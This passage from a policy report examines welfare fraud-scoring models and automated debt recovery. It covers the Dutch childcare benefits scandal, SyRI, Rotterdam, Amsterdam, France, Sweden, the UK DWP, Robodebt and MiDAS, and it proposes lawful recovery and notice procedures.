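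The model therefore explains only part of the harm. It selected some of the parents whom officials checked, and it discriminated against foreign parents by selecting them more often. The debts were so large because the tax authority read the law to mean that one missing receipt could cost a parent a year's allowance, and officials withheld payment plans. If the office had never used a model, its anti-fraud team would still have pursued whole childminding agencies. If it had used the model with a proportional rule for debts, most flagged parents would have faced an unfair demand for receipts and perhaps a small bill.

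The Dutch state has been compensating parents since 2020. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, in February 2026. Compensation totals over €1.7 billion, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. The average is about €40,400 per recognised victim, which implies around 42,000 recognised victims. About 60% of them received the minimum of €30,000.

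Many parents are also claiming for other losses, such as a house or a business. The foundation that handles many of these claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In July, the junior minister responsible told parliament that press reports of possible overcompensation under the compensation scheme had raised questions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026).

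The state may still have to pay more. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, as the MPs van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) note in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### The SyRI ruling

While parents were still fighting their debts, the Dutch state was in court defending a broader fraud search called System Risk Indication (SyRI). SyRI combined records from several public bodies on subjects such as work, tax, benefits, housing and debts. A risk model compared the records and flagged addresses that seemed worth investigating. Municipalities had used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods.

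Privacy groups and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a system used to choose people for fraud investigation. The state refused to disclose the model's indicators because fraudsters might adapt to them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Without the indicators, neither the court nor the people affected could check whether the system selected people for being poor or having a migrant background. The state did not appeal.

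The ruling leaves room for risk scores whose workings someone independent can examine.

### Rotterdam's model and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair one

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used its own model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to reinvestigate. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model and its training data, tested the model, and published the results with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023. Outsiders could therefore examine how the model worked, which the SyRI court could not do for SyRI.

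The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships, skill in Dutch and caseworkers' subjective notes. It was trained on 12,707 past investigations, whose recorded outcomes did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. The city treated the highest-scoring tenth of recipients as high risk, but a high score could mean only that someone was likely to fill in a form wrongly.

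The journalists changed one characteristic of a person at a time and compared the scores. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score. Young people also scored higher, although the model had learned this strong pattern from only a handful of cases in the training data. In 2021, Rotterdam's audit office had warned about possible bias, and the city had stopped using the model.

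Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications and sent the doubtful ones to investigators. The city left out sex, age and nationality and used only 15 inputs, such as a person's assets and past benefits. It chose a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score. It also paid for outside advice and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

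The first version of the model, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. Other inputs can carry much of the same information as nationality. The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training, so that having a migrant background was no longer correlated with having been found at fault. This removed most of the difference on past data.

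In 2023 Amsterdam tested the model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the city had hoped and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the model that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

One short pilot cannot settle whether a fair welfare model is possible, though Trouw and *MIT Technology Review*, which published the story with Lighthouse Reports in 2025, treated it as a test of that question. A likely reason for the failure is that the developers balanced the model on people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, who differ as a group from new applicants. Dropping a model does not remove bias. The work went back to caseworkers, whose choices are harder to test because nobody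 can rerun them with one fact changed.

### France and Sweden

Since about 2010, France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, has scored the households it pays, and it uses the scores to choose many of the households its inspectors visit. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of two older versions. Low income, unemployment, receiving the minimum income benefit and living in a poor neighbourhood all raised the score, as did working while receiving a disability allowance. The code includes the weights, so anyone can see whether each factor raises or lowers the score.

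The CNAF answered that the score looks for incorrect payments, most of which are honest mistakes, that nationality is not an input, and that an inspector makes the decision. Even if all of this is true, a score that predicts errors well can still send most of the intrusive inspections to the poorest people. Poor households depend on benefits that change with their income, so they have to report it often and have more chances to make a mistake.

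The fund can reduce those errors in other ways. Since March 2025, for example, the French state has filled in known income on the forms for two of these benefits. In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including Amnesty International, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring. In late 2025 the case was still pending and the fund was still using a score.

Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming money for days at home with a sick child. In 2018 the government's inspectorate concluded that the model did not treat people equally, and the agency rejected the analysis. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* then obtained data on 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random.

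The journalists used the random group to estimate how common errors were among all claimants and compared that with the people the model chose. In 2024 they reported that the model had selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than their errors justified. The agency said its system complied with Swedish law and declined to disclose how it worked. It has since reportedly stopped using the model, after the privacy regulator opened an inquiry.

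### Britain's model for advance payments

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, wait weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay later. After the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) moved these requests online, it suspected fraud in about 100,000 of them over a year and a half. Since 2021 a model has scored requests for fraud risk before payment, and staff decide on those it rates as high risk.

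The department's safeguards are better than those of the Dutch benefits office. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff receive the flagged requests mixed with others from a control group. They see no score and are not told which requests the model chose, which should limit automation bias. Genuine claimants whom the model flags get their money one day later at the median, though the median does not show how long the slowest cases take.

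The assessment compares how often the model flagged each group and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. The department counts a flag as correct if staff refuse the request. Each figure is a multiple of a comparison group's figure.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
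| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

The model's results for people aged 55 to 65 are clearly bad, because it flags them far more often than people aged 35 to 44 and is right less often. If 20% of flags on the younger group were correct, only about 12% would be correct for the older group, and the model would wrongly flag older people about three times as often.

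Fairness by nationality is harder to judge. A flag is about as likely to be right for a foreign claimant as for a British one, which many statisticians would accept as fair. But honest foreign claimants are more than twice as likely as honest British ones to be wrongly flagged. Both can be true when the measured fraud rates differ. If two groups have fraud rates of 2% and 4%, and a model catches 80% of the fraud in each with a precision of 25%, it will flag 4.9% of honest people in the first group and 10% in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that a score cannot equalise both precision and error rates across groups with different base rates, unless it makes no mistakes.

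DWP warns against concluding that some groups are more dishonest, because fraudsters lie about who they are. It also treats a result as good if both figures move in the same direction, but this test misses a serious fault. Couples pass because both of their figures are below 1, even though a flag on a couple is only a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person.

The department concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it. In August 2026 Britain's monitor of EU citizens' rights closed its inquiry after seeing classified information, satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). That answers a complaint like the Dutch one, but the first version of Amsterdam's model also left out nationality and still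 flagged migrants more often.

DWP has not been able to test the model for bias by race, sex or disability, because too few flagged claimants answered its equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that this may make the system "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department also blacked out 17 fields in its public record of the model, arguing that the details could help fraudsters. The Dutch state had made a similar argument about SyRI.

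The savings are small. Trendall reports that over three years staff refused around 7,000 requests the model had flagged, which directly saved less than £5 million. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25 alone. It did not tell Trendall's publication whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. The department credits its other controls with preventing far more fraud.

DWP's main evidence for the model is that it finds fraud 2.9 times as often as checks of a control sample do. The department says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk, the ratio could not exceed 2, so the department presumably drew the same fraction of each group.

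Calculating the model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, requires both the ratio and the share of requests that are fraudulent. DWP estimates fraud and error on advances at £0 to £60 million, or at most 7.5% of the money. If fraudulent requests are about as large as honest ones, at most about 22% of the model's flags are correct (2.9 × 7.5%). The department's most senior official told MPs that it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the share of requests that are fraudulent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

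In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of these referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The reply, in *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), was that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures on referrals or outcomes. The reply is consistent with DWP's use of the advances model only if a staff check on a request suspected of being fraudulent does not count as an investigation.

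A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a live test of a second model. It helps choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. *Targeted Case Review*, by the advice charity Welfare Benefits Unit, explains that these reviews can uncover underpayments, overpayments or fraud. A claimant the model picks could therefore end up accused of fraud without any "direct" referral. DWP could still prevent many of the problems described here by publishing how often random and model-chosen reviews raise and lower payments before it expands the test.

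### What random selection costs and why some is needed

An agency could avoid biased scores by choosing everyone it checks at random. In the first example, 6,500 random checks would find 130 people committing fraud, compared with 1,600 under the model, and would put 6,370 honest people through a check instead of 4,900. If a check takes two hours at $40 an hour, each fraud found would cost $4,000 instead of $325. A programme with little fraud and a small investigation team would have trouble defending that, so it is better to use random selection for only a small share of the checks.

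Unless some people are chosen for investigation at random, a model learns from data shaped by its own earlier selections. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 10,000 claimants each and the same fraud rate of 2%. Investigators check 1,000 people in the first and 200 in the second, and find 20 and 4 cases of fraud. If the developers count everyone else as honest, the first neighbourhood appears to have five times as much fraud. The model then directs more investigators there, they find more fraud, and the next version rates the neighbourhood as even riskier. Training only on the people investigated avoids this mistake, but they may have been picked on a tip-off or a hunch and may not resemble other claimants.

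Random checks also show what a model misses. In the first example, 400 people committing fraud are among the 93,500 claimants with no flag, and checking flagged cases would not find them. An agency that checks only flagged cases cannot tell whether fraud has fallen or fraudsters have learned to avoid being flagged. People who work out which details raise a score can avoid them, but this does not reduce their chance of being selected at random.

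If the agency chose 5% of its 6,500 checks at random, it would find only about 73 fewer cases of fraud, out of 1,600. At a 2% fraud rate, the 325 random checks would turn up six or seven cases a year, so the agency would need to pool several years of results before comparing men with women, or one nationality with another.

Many agencies already take random samples of claims for other purposes. The US does so to calculate SNAP's payment error rate. In Britain, DWP samples claims to measure fraud and error, and the benefits it sampled made up 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to the NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026). An agency could run its score on the sampled claims, without investigating anyone new, to see how many wrong payments the score would have caught and whom it would have wrongly flagged.

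People chosen at random have given the agency no reason to suspect them, so it should keep paying them during the check. The agency can truthfully tell them in its letter that it picks some claims by lottery. Investigators should handle these cases the same way as those the model chose, without knowing which are which, because if they checked the random group less thoroughly, they would find less fraud in it and the model would look better than it is.

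## Claiming back an overpayment

When a review or investigation shows that an agency has overpaid someone, the agency usually has to claim the money back. It then becomes a creditor and has to prove the debt.

For each payment period, the office must prove how much it paid, how much the person was entitled to, and the difference. Suppose a clerk types the cook's share of the rent as $612 instead of $512. The office pays her $628 a month when she is entitled to $598, and notices the error after four months. It can prove its claim with the payment records, the lease and a calculation for each month under the rules then in force. She owes $30 for each of the four months, or $120 in total.

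In general, the debt is the sum over all periods of Pₜ − E(yₜ), where Pₜ is the payment in period t, yₜ is the person's income in that period, and E is the benefit the rules give for that income. The agency has records of its payments, and a rule engine can calculate E, so most disputes are about the income. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an average in place of yₜ.

### A false debt, step by step

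Robodebt is the popular name for the way Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, recovered benefit overpayments between July 2015 and November 2019. The department obtained from the tax office the amount each employer had reported paying a person, usually for a whole tax year. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the department's software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

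Suppose a single man with no children is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the 2014–15 tax year. He lives on Newstart Allowance, which was then the main unemployment benefit, and truthfully reports no income. He then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. His employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it calculates A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight he was on benefit.

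Under that year's income test, he could earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit. He lost 50 cents for each dollar between A$100 and A$250, and 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce his benefit by A$75 plus A$450, or A$525. That is more than the full payment of about A$515, so the software calculates that he was entitled to nothing. It generates a claim for 13 payments, about A$6,700, and the department's 10% penalty brings the demand to nearly A$7,400, although he owes nothing.

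If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have put A$2,000 in each of the last 13 fortnights and found nothing wrong. Employers only had to give the tax year, so whether someone received a demand could depend on how a payroll clerk had filled in a form.

An average is accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report on the method, points out on Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because Australia's tax year ends in June and its academic year ends around November. A student who graduates and starts work in January looks the same in the tax data as the man in the example.

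### How claimants came to bear the burden of proof

Centrelink had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide pay details. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), which reprints the overview of the commission's report, describes how the department replaced this work with a letter telling the person to explain the difference online.

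If the person did not reply, the software used the average. It also used the average when people logged in and confirmed the employer's annual total, which was often correct. Nobody warned them that the department would use their answer to calculate a debt. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

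Few people could disprove a debt. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, but its website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers had since closed. The department left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online, and the debt notices did not explain how the amount was calculated.

Deanna Amato had claimed benefits while she was a student. Centrelink sent eight letters to an address she had left, and when she did not reply, it raised a debt of A$2,754, including a penalty. She first heard of it when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019) recounts that after she sued, Centrelink asked her former employer and her bank for records, which it had always had the power to do, and found that it had overpaid her A$1.48.

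Officials defended averaging as the best evidence available when someone failed to reply. Many tax authorities similarly estimate the income of people who don't file a return and leave them to prove the estimate wrong, but they have a statutory power to do so. Australia's social security law gave Centrelink no such power, though it did allow Centrelink to ask employers about people's earnings.

### Warnings and the 2019 court order

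The department and its partner, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, had many chances to stop.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advised that the law required actual fortnightly income | Wrote a cabinet proposal that left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact | Launched the full online system in September 2016 |
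| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and the Australian Council of Social Service described wrong debts | Told the public that the system had not changed |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked whether averaging was lawful | Misled the Ombudsman, whose report then found the debts accurate |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove a debt | Recalculated those debts and kept averaging for everyone else |
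| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Never had the draft finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not prove a debt | Ended the practice in November |

The royal commission concluded that the Robodebt pilot alone should have alarmed officials. It calculated that 60% of the planned reviews would have ended in debts that were probably inaccurate, according to passages quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

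Amato's case ended the practice. The government conceded that it had acted unlawfully by averaging her income, adding the penalty and taking her refund. On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made an order by consent, without a full trial. According to The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the order stated that Centrelink "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount it claimed.

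The Federal Court of Australia's later ruling in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) defined the invalid debts more precisely. A debt was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and Centrelink had replaced the income a person reported with a higher figure averaged from tax data, without other evidence to support it. Averaging was still allowed where such evidence existed, and an employer's letter confirming the same wage every fortnight would have been enough.

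### Refunds, two settlements and the officials

The court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In May 2020 it announced that it would refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts.

The Australian government settled the Robodebt class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, for about A$112 million on top of the refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He called the scheme a massive failure of public administration, but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

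The royal commission then obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In July 2023 Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had been dishonest and had colluded to hide its lack of a legal basis. Her report also recorded that some people had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

In 2024 two claimants asked the court to reopen the settlement because of this evidence. The new claim was for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach set aside the 2021 approval on 23 June 2026 and approved a second settlement with A$475 million in compensation. A litigation funder receives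 A$35 million of that. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the rest averages about A$3,500 each.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for people from whom the government had collected money it was not owed. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for injury or psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for distress. Some bereaved relatives can also claim. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the robodebt scheme stopped.

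A public service inquiry ended in 2024 with fines and demotions but no dismissals. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in 2015. It did not send either case to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

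Until December 2020, Centrelink also used a milder form of averaging called income apportionment. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, staff divided the pay evenly by day. The errors were smaller than Robodebt's and could understate or overstate what a person owed. Under the income test above, a man who earned A$700 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should have lost A$345 of benefit, but would have lost only A$270 if his pay was split equally between them. If he had instead earned A$1,000 in his first week off benefit, and the payslip also covered his last week on benefit, apportionment would have assigned A$500 to a benefit fortnight and created a false debt of A$225.

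In 2023 the Ombudsman concluded that this method had been unlawful too. In late 2025 parliament made it lawful retrospectively and set up a scheme to pay affected people up to A$600. Parliament passed no such retrospective law for Robodebt's debts, although the royal commission noted that averaging would have needed one from the start.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Centrelink by using software to accuse people of fraud. The agency made fraud findings automatically with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) from October 2013 to August 2015. The system cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

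MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. Where an employer had reported pay for a whole quarter, the software could spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. A welder who earned $1,000 a week for seven weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits for six weeks would appear to have earned $538 in each of those six weeks.

The software then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account that she had stopped checking once her benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, the software recorded fraud, and the agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest. For an alleged overpayment of $3,000, that came to $15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

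When the state reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed 93% of them, so it had falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. A fuller review of about 40,000 automated findings found an error rate of 85%. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 fraud findings, and 44% of those were also wrong. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

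In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which claimants filed in 2015, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people share the money, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The average share is under $7,000 before legal fees, and the agency had accused far more people than the settlement covers.

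In *Cahoo*, a federal case, claimants sued individual officials and the contractors that had worked on the system. In 2019 an appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claims against the officials, but in 2023 it upheld a judgment for the defendants. Claimants therefore had more success against the state than against the people who designed and ran MiDAS.

### Why a better model would not have fixed this

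Robodebt and MiDAS raised debts using software that compared records, divided totals and applied fixed rules, without machine learning. In both schemes, the agency treated an inference about someone's income as proof and silence as an admission, and demanded repayment before anyone had looked at the evidence.

A modern model could estimate a student's fortnightly pay better than a flat average could, perhaps by learning that students earn most in the summer. But a general pattern in students' earnings does not prove what one student earned in a particular fortnight.

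A well-calibrated 80% estimate that someone was overpaid is usually not enough to justify demanding repayment, even though a civil creditor has to prove a debt only on the balance of probabilities. If an agency sends demands to 10,000 people, each with an 80% chance of having been overpaid, about 2,000 of them owe nothing, and the agency has no evidence that separates them from the rest. The estimate also doesn't show how much anyone owes. A court might accept it if no better evidence existed, but in most cases the agency can ask for a payslip. In Amato's case, asking the employer and the bank reduced the debt by more than 99.9%.

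### The case for recovering money

Agencies have good reasons to recover overpayments. The money belongs to the public, and people who report all their earnings can fairly resent a neighbour who keeps an overpayment by reporting none. Before Robodebt, Centrelink's data matching found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff examined about 20,000 of them. Some of the rest must have been real overpayments, so the department was right to look for a cheaper way to find them.

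The royal commission accepted that some people who received Robodebt letters may have owed significant sums. The government refunded their money too if it had used averaging in any part of the calculation, so it gave up some debts that it could have proved.

Proper checks would have been cheaper. If an officer earning A$50 an hour had spent four hours on each of the 433,000 people, the work would have cost about A$87 million, less than a fifth of the compensation in the second settlement. The department had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but according to The New Daily, the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

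Some debts are too small to justify the work. If it takes three hours at $40 an hour to prove the cook's $120 overpayment, the office gains nothing by recovering it. US rules let states skip SNAP claims of $125 or less against households that have left the programme, but the cook is still receiving benefits, so her office may have to claim the money.

### A lawful recovery procedure

1. If two records don't match, the agency searches its own files for an explanation before writing to anyone, as HMRC now does with its payroll data.

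2. The agency confirms that it has reached the person. A reply or a phone call is enough, but a letter sent to the last known address is not, especially years after the person stopped claiming. The letter asks about the specific figure in dispute and includes a phone number.

3. The agency collects evidence for each period. If the claimant no longer has her payslips, an officer asks the employer or the bank. A person compares any figure that creates or increases a debt with the original document. If the person doesn't reply, the officer still has to get the evidence.

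4. A rule engine calculates the entitlement for each period, including those in which the agency paid too little, and the agency subtracts the underpayments where the law allows. An officer checks the result and signs the claim. The claimant receives a statement that shows, for each period, what the agency paid, what she was owed and the evidence for the difference.

5. Nobody records fraud or adds a penalty until a trained person has found that the claimant knowingly gave false information or hid something. That person needs to see the question the claimant was asked, her answer, and anything that shows what she understood at the time. For SNAP, a hearing official needs clear and convincing evidence of intent, a higher standard than for the debt itself. An unanswered questionnaire is not evidence of intent.

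6. The agency does not collect while the claimant disputes the debt. Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended this for Australia, subject to any express legal authority to the contrary. Some people will dispute a debt only to delay paying it, but the delay costs little. At 5% interest, waiting six months for the cook's $120 costs the office $3.

7. Once the debt is settled, the agency collects it at a rate the household can afford. For SNAP debts that do not involve fraud, a state can normally deduct 10% of the monthly benefit, or $10 if that is more. The cook would lose about $60 a month for two months.

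8. The agency writes off what it cannot prove. If the evidence establishes an overpayment in nine fortnights out of 13, it claims for nine. It does not estimate the other four, or claim back the whole year as the Dutch benefits office did. There should also be a time limit, because payslips disappear and employers close. Australia removed its six-year limit on recovering benefit debts in 2016, and the royal commission recommended bringing it back.

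## Notices, appeals and putting errors right

A claimant usually learns from a letter that an agency has refused or cut her benefit. She cannot challenge a mistake until she finds it, so the letter must show how the agency reached its result. *Goldberg* already requires a state to give detailed reasons before it ends a welfare benefit, but the USDA reviews described earlier found many SNAP notices inaccurate or unclear.

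### What a notice has to contain

Take the earlier example of a family that an office refuses because software records $900 of fortnightly pay as weekly, so that the rule engine calculates a monthly income of $3,870 instead of $1,935. The office might send the mother, a warehouse worker with two children, this letter:

> We have denied your application for SNAP. Reason code 214: household income exceeds program standards (7 CFR 273.9). You have the right to request a fair hearing within 90 days.

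The letter cites a real regulation and matches the record. But the worker can't tell from it what the office thinks she earns, and she may conclude that the limit is lower than she had heard. From the same file, the office could have written:

> We have refused your SNAP application of 3 November 2026 because the monthly income we calculated for you is above the limit. The payslip you uploaded, dated 30 October, shows pay of $900 but not how often your employer pays you. We treated this as weekly pay, which comes to $3,870 a month ($900 × 4.3). A household of three cannot get SNAP if its income before deductions is above $2,960 a month (7 CFR 273.9(a)(1)), but a different test applies if someone in the household is disabled or aged 60 or over. If your employer pays you every two weeks, your income is $1,935 a month and you would probably get at least $408 a month in SNAP. In that case, you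 can call 555-0100 and we can correct this without a hearing. If you disagree for any reason, you can ask for a free hearing until 16 February 2027, by phone, online, by post or at any office. You can see your file first and bring someone to help you. We enclose a form.

She would stop at the word "weekly". Each part of the letter lets her catch a different mistake. If the income figure had come from a database, the source might show her that the figure belonged to someone with the same name. The calculation would expose a wrong conversion factor, and the rule would let an adviser check whether the office had used last year's limit. Enclosing the form for challenging the decision meets a request from claimants, who told DWP in research on Britain's main disability benefit that they wanted it sent with the decision letter.

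A refusal letter can't list every fact that would have changed the result, or nobody would read it. The office should pick unconfirmed facts that would reverse the decision by themselves. It should also give every ground for the refusal. Otherwise a claimant may correct her pay figure and be refused again on a ground she could have answered the first time. If the office knows enough to write this letter, it could also phone the claimant before refusing.

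### Where the reasons come from

Suppose the office had relied on a risk score of 0.72, and the vendor's software listed the factors that raised it most: two employers in a year (+0.11) and a change of address (+0.08). Those numbers may describe the model accurately, but they are not legal reasons, because no regulation makes moving house a ground for refusing food assistance. The worker could not rebut them either, because she did move, and evidence about why she moved would not affect the score. Two models that predict equally well can also give the same feature different weights, so the reason she was given would depend on which model the state bought.

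A rule engine can supply a legal reason if it keeps a trace, which is a record of every condition it tested, the values it used and the result. The worker's trace might include this entry:

```
gross_income_test: FAILED
  rule:       7 CFR 273.9(a)(1), limits in force from 1 October 2026
  limit:      $2,960 (household of 3)
  income:     $3,870 = $900 x 4.3
  pay:        $900, copied from payslip of 30 October
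  frequency:  weekly, inferred by software, not confirmed
```

When a rules engine refuses a claim, the condition that failed is the reason for the refusal, and ordinary software can copy the figures and the citation from the engine's trace into the letter. To fill in "What would change our decision", the software reruns the engine with each unconfirmed fact changed and lists the changes that reverse the result. If a programmer misread the regulation, the trace will give the wrong reason without showing the error, but a lawyer can check that reason against the cited regulation.

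### Checking an explanation by logic

Agencies will keep sending letters that caseworkers wrote or that old systems assembled from templates. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested whether software can catch the ones that make no legal sense. They had OpenAI's o1 model translate each provision of California's food assistance manual into a logical rule with its citation, then translate the explanation in a notice into the same vocabulary. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true together, compared the rules, the facts of the case, the explanation and the decision, and returned the rules involved in any conflict.

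The test used 50 hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla paired each one with a copy in which they reversed the outcome but left the explanation unchanged. The solver was supposed to accept the originals and reject the copies. Its accuracy was 0.977, and all the mistakes were in the student cases.

It was much worse at naming the rule that a reversed decision broke. Its F1 score was 0.83 for citizenship but only 0.51 for income, which is the subject of many SNAP disputes. An F1 score of 1 means naming exactly the right rules, and both missing and extra rules lower the score.

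Reversing the outcome makes an error easy to detect. Any clerk would notice the contradiction in "Your income is above the limit, so we have approved your claim." Real notices go wrong by citing an old limit, overlooking an exception or leaving out a second reason, and the experiment included no such letters. It also used only cases that depended on a single provision. The 0.977 therefore does not estimate how many bad notices the tool would catch.

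One of the 50 cases shows that a notice can pass the solver's check without serving the claimant well. In June 2020 San Diego County wrote to a man who lived alone that it was ending his benefit because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The solver correctly accepted this, since his income was $2,678.41 and the limit was $2,082. At the hearing in September he did not dispute his $728.11 in wages or $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, but said somebody had told him the unemployment benefit would not count. A letter listing both sums and the rule that counts unemployment benefit as income might have settled the matter in June.

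A coherent notice can also rest on incorrect facts. The warehouse worker's first letter would pass the solver's check because $3,870 is more than $2,960. An agency could run this check on every letter as an inexpensive screen, as long as staff also compare a sample of letters with the original documents.

### How many errors appeals correct

When officials defend an automated system, they often point out that people can appeal its mistakes. South Africa's Treasury made this argument about the bank checks. Britain publishes enough about its Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people with a long-term illness or disability, to test that defence. A claimant who disagrees with a PIP decision must ask DWP to reconsider it before she can appeal to an independent tribunal.

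Between April 2013 and September 2020, DWP left 780,000 PIP awards unchanged after reconsideration, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) by the law reform charity JUSTICE. Only 46% of those claimants appealed, yet claimants won 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing. DWP conceded 13% of all appeals lodged before they reached a hearing.

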